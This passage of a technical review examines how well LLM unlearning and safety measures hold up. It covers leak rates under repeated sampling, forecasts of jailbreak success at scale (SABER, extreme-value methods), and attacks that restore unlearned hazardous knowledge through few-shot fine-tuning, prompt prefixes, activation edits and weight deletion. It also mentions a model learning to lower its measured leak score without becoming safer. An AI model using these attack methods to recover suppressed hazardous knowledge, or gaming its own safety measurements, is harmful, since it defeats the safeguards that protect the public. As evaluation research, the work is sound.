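BLUR-NPO is a version of NPO that treats forgetting and retention as nested problems instead of adding their losses together. LoUK is another recent unlearning method, and RULE-GradDiff is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method. Scholten and colleagues proposed the entropy penalty to reduce leaks under sampling by making answers about forgotten material less varied. In this test, the model with the penalty leaked slightly more than plain NPO at every k.

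Scores rose even higher on MUSE-News, where NPO went from 0.23 at k = 1 to 0.94 at k = 128, and the original model went from 0.38 to 0.97.

For NPO on TOFU, sampling raised the average leak rate only slightly, from 19.0% with greedy decoding to 20.5%, because two changes nearly cancelled out. Questions that were safe under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples, while questions that had leaked under greedy decoding did so in only 62.4%. A single query is therefore about as likely to leak as before, but asking many times can produce leaks on questions that had looked safe.

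### Why top-p matters more than temperature

On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with k when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1, but it grew clearly when top-p was 1, even at a temperature of 0.2. Both settings mattered on MUSE-News, but top-p again had the larger effect.

The definitions of the two settings suggest why. Suppose the model gives a wrong token probability 2/3 and the forgotten token probability 1/3. With a top-p of 0.2, the forgotten token never appears, however many answers the evaluator draws. A temperature of 0.2 raises the ratio between the two probabilities to the fifth power, from 2:1 to 32:1. The forgotten token then appears in about 3% of answers, so it has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 128 answers.

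The same thing happened with a TOFU question about the name of an author born in Tel Aviv. At a temperature of 0.2 and top-p of 0.2, the most revealing of 128 answers from the NPO model gave the wrong name, "Amos Golan". When top-p was raised to 1, the correct name, Moshe Ben-David, appeared. The reference model, which was never taught the answer, said "Amos Golan" in both cases, so the NPO model appears to have retained knowledge that the narrow setting had hidden.

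### How one token brings back the rest

Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute many leaks to a cascade. Unlearning makes the first token of an unlearned answer unlikely, but if sampling picks it, the model completes the answer with high confidence.

Researchers drew 500 answers per question on MUSE-News and, in the answers that leaked, measured the probability of each token given the tokens before it. One question asked the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. After the pound sign, the model gave "4" an average probability of 0.18. The probability rose to 0.86 by the final "0".

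A cascade, in which the first token of an answer makes the rest likely, greatly raises the chance of a leak, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If unlearning lowered the probability of every token in a six-token answer to 0.18, the whole answer would appear about once in 29,000 samples. If it lowered only the first to 0.18 and left the other five at 0.8, the answer would appear in about 6% of samples and almost certainly at least once in 128.

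The driving-test example is weak evidence because its averages rest on only two leaked answers out of 500. Prices also often end in 50, so a model never trained on the article might well complete "£45." with "50" too. To show that the high probabilities come from the unlearned article, an evaluator would have to find lower ones in the never-taught reference model, using the same measurement.

### A model that never saw the answers also leaks

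The reference model was never trained on the 20 authors, yet its leak@k on TOFU rises from 0.169 at k = 1 to 0.622 at k = 128. That is an increase of 0.453, compared with 0.539 for NPO over the same range. Guessing alone can therefore produce much of the growth that looks like returning knowledge.

Many TOFU facts are easy to guess. The invented authors have genres, parents with ordinary jobs and a gender identity, and a model trained on 180 similar authors can predict the kind of answer expected. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, found the same thing with a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They instructed their judge to ignore anything a model could plausibly infer from the question, but it still flagged leaks in 23.75% of the never-taught model's answers. They attribute this to the similarity between the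 forgotten and retained authors.

Models can also guess facts from the news. One MUSE-News question is which number will replace route 666 on a bus line to Hel, in Poland. The model retrained without the article gave the correct answer, 669, in at least one of 64 samples. It also gave the correct figures for an amount of stolen data (100 gigabytes) and for job cuts at Vodafone (11,000). Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, and others may come from related text left in its training data.

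Four-option questions show the problem in its purest form. If a model guesses at random and independently each time, the chance that at least one of k guesses is correct is 1 − (3/4)^k:

| k | Chance of at least one correct guess |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 8 | 90% |
| 16 | 99% |

A model that knew every answer could beat the guesser by only one percentage point at k = 16. More samples make this kind of test less informative.

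A leakage curve is therefore evidence of retained knowledge only where it is higher than the curve of a never-taught model. This comparison also corrects for the scorer's false alarms if they are equally common for both models. The model unlearned with NPO shows such evidence on TOFU. Its score exceeds the never-taught model's by 0.037 at k = 1, 0.121 at k = 32 and 0.123 at k = 128, the last of which is about half of the original model's gap of 0.264. Sampling noise cannot explain a gap that large, because the scores at k = 128 had a standard deviation of only 0.007 when Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated the sampling process 25 times for one model.

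Beyond about 32 samples, the scores keep rising, but the gaps between the models and the reference do not. Even the original model's lead over the reference is slightly smaller at k = 128 than at k = 32. Greedy decoding is also more informative here than its reputation suggests. It shows 19.0% leakage for NPO and 8.3% for the reference, and this 10.7-point gap is nearly as large as the one after 128 samples. An evaluator can therefore learn a good deal from greedy answers by comparing them with those of a never-taught reference. Without that comparison, even thousands of samples may reveal little.

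Guessing also limits how useful a leak is to a user. Leak@k uses the correct answer to find the most revealing response, but someone who doesn't know the price of a driving test can't tell which of 500 answers is right. A rare correct answer is most dangerous when the user can check it, as with a password or code.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Plain sampling recovered between 4% and 96% of the single-fact answers that the models had seemed to forget. The recovery rate for one method, PALU, was 4% on Llama 3.1 8B and 52% on Qwen3-14B, so results for one model do not carry over to another. The study had no guessing baseline, so its rates include lucky guesses and do not measure how much knowledge remained.

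An unlearned model's score can even exceed that of a model with all the knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports newer TOFU results in which an RMU model had a leak@64 of 96.7%, compared with 84.3% for the original model. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught the model more about the fictional authors in TOFU. One possible explanation is that its answers were more varied, which gave it more chances of a lucky match.

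### When a score falls below the reference

BLUR-NPO and LoUK both score below the never-taught reference at every k on TOFU. A model with no knowledge of TOFU's authors should score about as well as the reference, so a much lower score suggests that training has pushed the model away from the correct answers rather than removed the knowledge completely.

Kim and colleagues found that a low leak rate can be misleading. On direct questions, their RMU model leaked in 4% of answers, far below the never-taught model's 23.75%. When they asked about the same facts indirectly, for instance by describing an author instead of giving the name, the RMU model leaked in 14.55% of answers. That was close to the original model's 15.6% and four times the never-taught model's 3.6%. The RMU model still had the knowledge and had only stopped using it when a question named the author.

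The unlearned models' direct answers also differed from those of a model that had never been taught the material. Kim and colleagues measured how likely the never-taught model would be to produce each response, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its own responses averaged 0.86, NPO's 0.05 and RMU's 0.0001. An outsider may be able to notice such differences from the text alone, and *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) turns this into a test of whether an observer can tell which questions a model has unlearned. For a never-taught model, the observer does no better than chance.

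An average below the reference's can also hide leaks on individual questions. One TOFU author, Ji-Yeon Park, writes about leadership. BLUR-NPO gave the wrong field, psychology, when sampled once, but produced "leadership" at least once in 128 samples. The never-taught reference still gave psychology after 128 samples. One question proves little, since the reference might have produced the right answer in another batch, but this example shows why evaluators should compare the two models on each question as well as on average.

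A low sampling score does not rule out other ways of recovering the knowledge. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that sampling recovered an average of 15% to 34% of forgotten answers, depending on the benchmark. Adding a short phrase that drew attention to key words in the question recovered 31% to 54%, even with greedy decoding. Their method tried several combinations of key words per question, so some of this advantage may come from extra guesses.

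Even a score that matches the retrained model's does not prove removal. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) examined 170 unlearned image-and-text models that were still usable. Of these, 132 had moved closer to the retrained model in their scores, but 159 had moved further from it in their internal activations.

### Why removal cannot mean zero probability

Unlearning cannot reduce an answer's probability to zero under untruncated sampling. A token's probability is proportional to an exponential of its score, and exponentials are always positive. Every string of tokens therefore has some probability, including a correct answer the model has never seen. (In practice, computers round extremely small numbers to zero.) With enough samples, any model will eventually produce any short answer.

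A model that was never taught an answer can still guess it by chance, and how many tries this takes depends on the question. If the answer is a year and the model spreads its guesses evenly over 50 candidates, it has a 92% chance of naming the right one at least once in 128 tries. If the answer is a random ten-digit number, the chance is about one in 80 million. Evaluators who want to use many samples should therefore choose facts that are very unlikely to be guessed.

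Setting top-p below 1 can make the probability of an answer exactly zero, but anyone who runs the model with other settings can undo this.

To count as removal, unlearning has to produce a model that matches a reference model that never learned the material. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, apply this standard to the probability of each answer. If the reference model gives the correct answer 2% of the time, the unlearned model should too. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that the models' internal representations should also match.

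### Gibberish that scores as no leakage

Sampling results on WMDP are harder to interpret because there is no reference model that was never taught the material. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that the RMU model's multiple-choice score rose with the number of samples, k. Random guessing would also produce a rise, so the rise alone is not evidence of knowledge.

The NPO model's score stayed at 26% for every k and every setting. Independent random guesses would have reached 90% by k = 8, so the model was not making a new random guess each time. A model that always picked the same letter would stay near 25%, whatever it knew. When the researchers added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it 94.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the RMU model and 12.4% for the original model.

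They also removed the answer options and let the models write freely. The RMU model revealed almost nothing when temperature and top-p were both 0.2, but when both were 1, it leaked more as k grew. This is better evidence than the multiple-choice result because a random guess is less likely to produce a relevant explanation than a correct option. In one case, the RMU model picked a wrong option but revealed sensitive information in its explanation.

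The NPO model scored zero for leakage at every k because it wrote gibberish. Asked which country's peanuts are most often contaminated with a certain fungus, it produced strings of symbols and then an instruction to review a kitchen appliance. Reisizadeh and colleagues call this over-forgetting, but they also describe NPO as a robust unlearning method on WMDP because of it. The second description goes too far, because gibberish shows only that the model does not express the knowledge under these conditions. RMU models also tend to write gibberish on hazardous topics, yet Łucki and colleagues restored most of one model's score. In their 2026 paper, Reisizadeh and colleagues report recovering hazardous content from the hidden layers of NPO models whose written answers scored close to zero.

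Reports of a leakage score should also give the share of answers that are coherent attempts at the question. If that share is close to zero, more samples will not help.

### Training a model on its own leaks

RULE, the method with the lowest scores on TOFU, uses repeated sampling as part of unlearning. Ordinary methods train on a fixed forget set, so they may suppress one wording of a fact and leave others likely. RULE starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning, then repeats three steps:

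1. Sample answers to the questions in the forget and retain sets. On TOFU, this means 20 answers per forget question and 5 per retain question.
2. Score the answers, and add the ones that give the correct information to the set their question came from.
3. Continue unlearning on the enlarged sets.

After three rounds, leak@128 on TOFU was 0.041. The model also scored slightly higher than the original on questions about the retained authors, averaging 0.397 against 0.369, so it had not simply stopped working. The whole process took about two hours, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning.

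But RULE trained on the same 400 questions that the test used, and it selected leaks with the same scorer. A low result shows that the model has learned to avoid answers the scorer accepts on those questions. It does not show how the model would answer new questions about the same authors.

MUSE-News is a fairer test because the researchers generated separate training questions from the articles and checked that none overlapped with the test set. RULE lowered the leak@128 of a BLUR-NPO model from 0.79 to 0.68, a much smaller gain than in the TOFU experiment. Leak@1 rose slightly, from 0.12 to 0.15, and the score on retained material fell from 0.24 to 0.20. The two experiments also used different models and data, so the separate questions may not account for the whole difference in gain.

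The TOFU score is also suspiciously good compared with the reference. A model that never saw the authors has a leak@128 of 0.622, while RULE's is 0.041. If the RULE model gives specific but wrong answers, it must be avoiding correct guesses that an ignorant model would make by luck, which it can do only if its weights carry information about which answers are correct. If a model answers a four-option question 200 times and picks A, B and D but never C, anyone who sees the pattern can infer that C is the answer. Such a model would fail Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, under which the weights must reveal nothing about the answer.

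The low score could also come from vague replies or refusals. These would not reveal the answer, but they would differ from the guesses of a model that never learned the material. Reading a sample of RULE's wrong answers would help tell these cases apart. Asking new questions about the same facts, with a different scorer, would show whether the suppression extends beyond the questions used in training.

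## Predicting failures at large sample counts from small tests

An evaluator can usually collect a few hundred answers per request, while a popular model answers billions of requests after release. The unbiased estimator of ASR@k does not work when k is larger than the number of answers collected, so evaluators have to forecast those values.

The simplest way to forecast failures is to put each request's observed failure rate into the cumulative formula. This underestimates the risk for requests that produced no harmful answers in the test. A request with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no harmful answers in 100 attempts. The forecast is then that it will never fail, although it would almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000 attempts.

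Two newer methods try to correct this. SABER forecasts what happens when people repeat the same requests more times, and a method from a team led by Anthropic forecasts what happens when the model receives more requests.

### More tries at the same requests

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, introduced SABER. The evaluator first makes n attempts at each harmful request and counts the successes. SABER assumes that the true success rates θ of the requests follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

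θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1).

The parameter α sets the shape of the density near zero. If α is below 1, the density concentrates there, so many requests are very hard to break. The average success rate is α/(α + β), so a larger β lowers it.

The next step is to find the α and β that best explain the counts. For given values, the chance of seeing k successes in n attempts at a randomly chosen request is

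P(k) = C(n, k) · B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the Beta function, the constant that makes the density add up to 1. This is called the Beta-binomial distribution. SABER multiplies these chances over all the requests and picks the α and β that make the product largest. A request with no successes therefore counts as evidence of a low rate, which need not be zero.

Finally, SABER calculates how many requests will survive N attempts. A request with success rate θ survives with probability (1 − θ)^N, and averaging this over the Beta distribution gives

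1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, the second factor is close to N^(−α), so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α).

The share of unbroken requests falls as a power of the number of attempts, N, even though each request's chance of surviving falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. Easy requests break early, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard and the overall decline slows. They prove that a power law with exponent α requires the density of θ, a request's chance of breaking on a single attempt, to behave like θ^(α−1) near zero. In one earlier experiment on Llama 3 8B, the unbroken share fell faster than any power law because the attack could break every request within the sampling budget,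 so none were hard enough to slow the decline.

Feng and colleagues mostly use an "anchored" version of the formula, which starts from the measured ASR@n and needs only α:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α.

Suppose 20% of requests get a harmful answer at least once in 100 tries, and α is 0.4. Raising the number of tries to 1,000 multiplies the share of requests that never get one by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4. That share falls from 80% to about 32%, so the forecast for ASR@1000 is about 68%.

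In this example the shortcut is too pessimistic, because the power law holds only when the number of tries is well above β. For a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and an ASR@100 of 20%, β must be about 134, and the exact formula gives an ASR@1000 of only 57%. Feng and colleagues correct for this by adding roughly β to the number of tries, but the correction was hardly necessary in their own experiments because the fitted β was never above about 16. Evaluators who test plain requests on a well-defended model should use the exact formula or the correction, because harmful answers are much rarer there.

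### How accurate SABER was

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench, with three attack methods, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true ASR@1000, then tried to predict it from 100 attempts. SABER's average error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. (The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the individual results average to 1.66, the figure in the abstract.)

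Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high. In the worst case, SABER predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which is more dangerous than overestimating because it makes a model look safer than it is.

The choice of judge mattered more than the forecasting error. For the same attack and model, the two judges' figures for the true ASR@1000 differed by 4.1 points on average and by up to 9.6. Even a precise forecast only predicts what a judge will flag, so it includes the judge's errors.

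The experiments also show that a single-attempt test can rank attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial text beat the Best-of-N attack when each had one attempt. By 15 attempts, Best-of-N was ahead, and at 1,000 it had broken 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained attacker. The fitted values of α were 0.37 for Best-of-N and 0.16 for the trained attacker. These values imply that after ten times as many attempts, about 43% of the previously unbroken requests would remain unbroken under Best-of-N, and 69% under the trained attacker. One passage in the paper associates a small α with rapidly growing risk, but the paper's formula implies that risk grows slowly when α is small.

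The forecasts in these tests extended to only ten times as many samples as the data, and the true ASR@1000 was at least 72% in every combination. The tests do not show how SABER would perform on a model that fails on only a few percent of requests. That case is harder to forecast, and it is the one a developer of a well-defended model would care about.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) used a Beta-binomial fit for this purpose before SABER did. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, they found that it predicted success rates better than the usual approach of fitting a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes. They object that the points used to fit the line all come from the same answers, so they are not independent, and that some are much noisier than others. The power law that the line assumes may also hold only at values of k larger than those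 tested.

The two teams give different advice on how to allocate a limited number of attempts. Kazdan and colleagues recommend sampling the hardest requests most, because easy ones provide little information about results at large k. Feng and colleagues find that using more requests helps. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, they estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. An evaluator with a fixed benchmark can't add requests, so sampling the hardest ones most is often the only practical option.

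### Requests that never fail

A Beta distribution gives no probability to a success rate of exactly zero. SABER's basic model uses this distribution, so it predicts that every request succeeds with enough attempts and that ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows. This limit follows from the choice of distribution and would be the same for any data.

Suppose an evaluator samples 100 answers to each of 100 requests, and 20 of the requests produce at least one harmful answer. The other 80 might never produce one, or each might produce one in every 10,000 answers on average. Even in the second case, there is a 45% chance that the test would find no harmful answers to those 80 requests. With 100,000 answers per request, the attack success rate would stay at about 20% in the first case but reach nearly 100% in the second. The test can barely distinguish the two cases, so the forecast depends on what the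 evaluator assumed about the other 80 requests.

In the 10,000-sample test by Angell and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B had no failures on 82% of the requests. A Beta curve fitted to those results would predict that the model fails on all of them, given enough samples.

In an appendix, Feng and colleagues offer an extension that sets aside a share π of unbreakable requests:

ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) · (1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)).

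This curve levels off at 1 − π, but the evaluator has to estimate π. To distinguish a request with a rate of zero from one with a rate of one in a million, the evaluator would have to draw far more answers than the forecast was supposed to require. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that sampling cannot resolve success rates below about one divided by the number of samples.

Statistical checks of the Beta assumption don't solve this problem, because a good fit only shows that the curve describes the rates the test could measure, and a long-range forecast depends on rates it couldn't measure. Feng and colleagues found that the distribution was consistent with the data in nine of their 12 combinations. The other three had borderline results or too many requests with rates near 0 or 1, and one of them produced SABER's largest error.

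A rate of one in 10^30 is effectively zero, because nobody will ever see the answer, and a fit to 100 samples provides no information about a rate that low. A forecast that climbs towards 100% as the sample count grows is therefore not evidence that the model still has the capability. Guessing alone can also make the forecast rise.

### More requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how bad the worst of the next 100,000 requests will be if a test of 1,000 finds no failures. They measure each request's elicitation probability p, the chance that a single sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities differ between requests even if no answer in the test was harmful, and the highest ones show how close the model came to failing.

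The method converts each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A probability of 0.001 has a score of −1.93, and a probability of 0.5 has a score of 0.37. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the top end of many distributions follows a nearly straight line,

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

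where a is negative because fewer requests reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test.

To forecast the worst of n requests, they look for the score Q that one request in n exceeds. At that score, S = 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The original paper prints log n − b in the last line, which appears to be a sign error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) re-examines the method and gives the formula with a plus sign. The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−Q)).

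For example, suppose that the highest probability among 1,000 requests is 10^(−3), the tenth highest is 10^(−5), and the line passes through both points. One request in 100 then has a probability of at least 10^(−5), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10^(−3), so each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the exponent by 0.6. The exponent becomes −1.8 for one request in 10,000 and −1.08 for one in 100,000. The highest probability among 100,000 requests should therefore be about 10^(−1.08), or 8%, although the highest in the test was only 0.1%. With the printed sign, the same line would give more than 99%.

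### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 requests for information about each. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both models.

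Of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the settings. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The comparison method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which assumes that −log p is log-normal. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the worst request 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. It did worse partly because it weights ordinary and extreme requests equally, while the risk comes mostly from the extreme ones.

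In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed sentence containing a key fact about the substance, because sampling would have taken a lot of compute. A model can reveal the same fact in many other words, so these probabilities are usually lower than the overall probability of a harmful answer.

They ran a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting an answer as useful if it contained a particular keyword. They drew 100 answers per request, or 500 where useful answers were especially rare, and forecast the probability of a useful answer for the worst of up to 10,000 requests. The average error was 0.17 according to the main text and 0.12 according to the appendix. Assuming instead that the worst request in the test would remain the worst gave an error of 0.29. This is better evidence that the method works on realistic outputs,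 although an answer can contain the keyword without giving correct instructions.

An attacker can be much more likely to succeed by trying many requests once each than by repeating one request. Suppose success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, which has a mean of 9%. If the attacker picks one request at random and tries it 100 times, the chance of at least one success is about 74%, because that request may have a very low success rate. If the attacker tries 100 randomly chosen requests once each, the chance is 99.99%. SABER's main forecast covers the first case. Jones and colleagues also forecast the second, which they call aggregate risk. Their forecasts from 1,000 test requests were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

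### When the test set lacks a kind of request

The straight-line method did much worse in a later test on real user prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested 11 open models with between 270 million and 32 billion weights. For all 11, the method underestimated this probability for the worst prompt. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

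Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to several causes. Chance differences between test sets add noise, which tends to make forecasts from the ten highest scores slightly too high. The tail may also curve away from the line in either direction. The most serious cause is a test that lacks a rare kind of request, because the line then describes only the common kinds and the forecast can be far too low.

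One experiment was built around requests that are too rare to appear reliably in a small test. The model had instructions to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the requests came from an automated search for prompts that would extract it. A test set of 44 requests has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the common requests carry no information about the rare ones, no method of fitting a line to the test results can correct for the missing requests.

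This may explain why Jones and colleagues saw fewer underestimates. For each substance, one model wrote all the requests from one set of instructions, so they varied less than requests from real users would, and a small sample probably resembled the rest.

Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. But the training changes the model, so an evaluator cannot use this method to learn how the original would have behaved. They also warn that a model might learn to lower its measured score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked for this in two larger models and found no leaks in 8,064 sampled continuations from each.

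### Measuring rare failures more directly

Another option is to make rare failures common enough to count, then correct the estimate for the increase. Angell and colleagues altered a model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, then sampled answers from the altered version. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered version. If the alteration made an answer 100 times as likely, that answer counts as a hundredth of a failure.

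This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also works without a fixed target sentence, because a judge can score any answer. However, the evaluator needs access to the weights, and the altered model must be able to produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original.

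Angell and colleagues then used these estimates to forecast the worst result on unseen requests. They used 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases from their rewording experiment to predict the risk from the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the paraphrases at random, so rewordings of the same request almost always ended up in both groups, which made this easier than predicting the response to a new topic.

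In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) propose estimating the probability of a rare failure in stages when a model's weights are private. They keep the most extreme prompts from each round, generate similar ones for the next, and multiply the probabilities of passing each stage. If one prompt in ten passes each of three stages, the final behaviour has a probability of one in 1,000. They used the method on ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but looked for excessively long or repetitive answers rather than harmful ones. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the researchers caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

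### Changing requests and adaptive attackers

Every forecast of this kind applies to a particular source of requests. Feng and colleagues note that α and β may change if the requests do, and Jones and colleagues did not test any such shift. Schwarzer and Niekum tested one by making forecasts from the mildest type of password request and checking them against the other types, and the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. A developer can reduce the problem by testing on recent user traffic, but a new group of users or a new use for the model can make that traffic out of date.

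Jones and colleagues also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test data, and going from 1,000 requests to a billion would take six. They suggest that the line could extend that far, but nobody has checked it at that scale, and a small error in the slope causes a larger error in the forecast the further the line is extended.

SABER assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that adapt to earlier answers. An attacker who reads each refusal and changes the next prompt accordingly can raise the chance of success from one attempt to the next. A forecast based on independent attempts will then be too low, even if it fits the original test well.

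## How scores change when the prompt, the activations or the weights are attacked

Repeated sampling shows only what the unmodified model produces, however many answers an evaluator draws. The evaluator can also attack the prompt, the activations or the weights, and compare the model's score under attack with its score without the attack to see how much of the capability the attack brought out.

### The fraction recovered

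A gain of 15 points means little by itself. If unlearning lowered a score by 16 points, nearly all of the loss has come back, but if it lowered the score by 45 points, only a third has. Dividing the gain by the loss puts different models and methods on one scale:

fraction recovered = (attacked − clean) / (original − clean).

A value of 0 means that the attack made no difference, and a value of 1 means that it restored the original score.

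Łucki and colleagues compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with safety training by DPO. In one test, they trained each version of Zephyr on five examples from the forget set. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology.

| Method | Clean score | After five forget-set examples | Fraction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 94% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.3% | 81% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 51% |

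For RMU, the calculation is (62.4 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 32.5 / 34.5, or about 0.94.

Lucky guesses raise all these scores but largely cancel out of the fraction. If a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, its score is s + (1 − s)/4, or 0.25 + 0.75s. Subtracting one score from another removes the 0.25, and dividing the differences cancels the 0.75, which leaves the share of lost answers that came back.

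The fraction is less reliable when unlearning lowered the score only slightly. A score on the 1,273 biology questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points, or 4% of RMU's 34.5-point gap. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, RMU lowered Zephyr's score only from 42.6% to 27.7%, and the standard error is about 7% of that gap. Łucki and colleagues concentrate on biology for this reason.

### Ten harmless examples

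The five forget-set examples covered hazardous biology, so they might have taught the model a little of what it had lost. The ten harmless samples that brought RMU back to 61.6% are stronger evidence because they came from the retain set, which covers general biology and does not overlap with the forget set. Ten retain-set examples also raised DPO to 57.0% and NPO to 52.7%. RMU regained 92% of its lost score, DPO 80% and NPO 66%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, fell by less than two points. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered completely.

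For NPO, ten harmless examples restored more of the lost score than five hazardous ones did. The comparison is rough because the numbers of examples differ, but it suggests that the content of the examples matters less than getting the model to answer again. The harmless examples for NPO and DPO were multiple-choice questions with answers, the same format as the test. Practice with the format could lead a model to choose a letter again, but that alone would give a score of only about 25%.

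Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that harmless examples can carry more information than they appear to. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on other questions from the same set rose significantly, even though facts about one invented author should reveal nothing about another. The model had probably learned patterns in how the questions were written.

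This objection is serious for TOFU but weaker for the WMDP result, because Feng, Xu and colleagues trained on 100 to 500 questions, while Łucki and colleagues used ten examples. (The objection paper also attributes RMU's 62.4% to five harmless examples, but that figure came from the forget set.) Training a reference model that was never taught the material on the same ten examples would show how much of the gain could have come from the examples themselves.

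### Attacks that need less than retraining

Łucki and colleagues also tried attacks that involved no further training. One added the same prefix to every question. Using the prefix requires control only of the prompt, but finding it required access to the model's internals. Another removed a direction in the activations that distinguished the unlearned model from the original. A third deleted selected weights, at most 2.4% of the total.

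| Attack | RMU | DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix in the prompt | 53.9% | 49.0% | 46.0% |
| Direction removed from activations | 64.7% | 50.7% | 45.1% |
| Selected weights deleted | 54.0% | 50.4% | 40.4% |

Removing the direction raised the RMU model's score slightly above the original model's 64.4%, so the fraction recovered was 101%. Because Łucki and colleagues had used the original model to find this direction, they repeated the attack using only the unlearned models. This version was weaker against RMU but still raised the three scores to between 49% and 56%.

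A small change in the test conditions could make an attack appear to fail. One prefix raised the score to 51.4% when the question had the usual chat formatting, but only to 31.2% without it. An evaluator who tested only without that formatting might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

### Whether unlearning differs from safety training

Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods mostly obscure knowledge, as safety training does. Their results support this for RMU. The RMU model recovered a larger fraction of its lost score than the DPO model under every attack above except the removal of directions found without using the original model. Deleting weights could not have restored the knowledge if unlearning had removed it.

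The methods are not fully equivalent, however. The logit lens shows which token a model ranks highest at an intermediate layer. Applied to the DPO model, it gave the correct letter for 48.2% of questions at the best layer, far above the model's clean score of 27.9%. (The paper's text gives 56%, but its table gives 48.2%.) The figure was 38.6% for NPO and only 31.8% for RMU. Someone who could read the activations but not change them would therefore learn much more from the DPO model than from the RMU model. But the RMU model still had the knowledge, since removing one direction from its activations restored its score.

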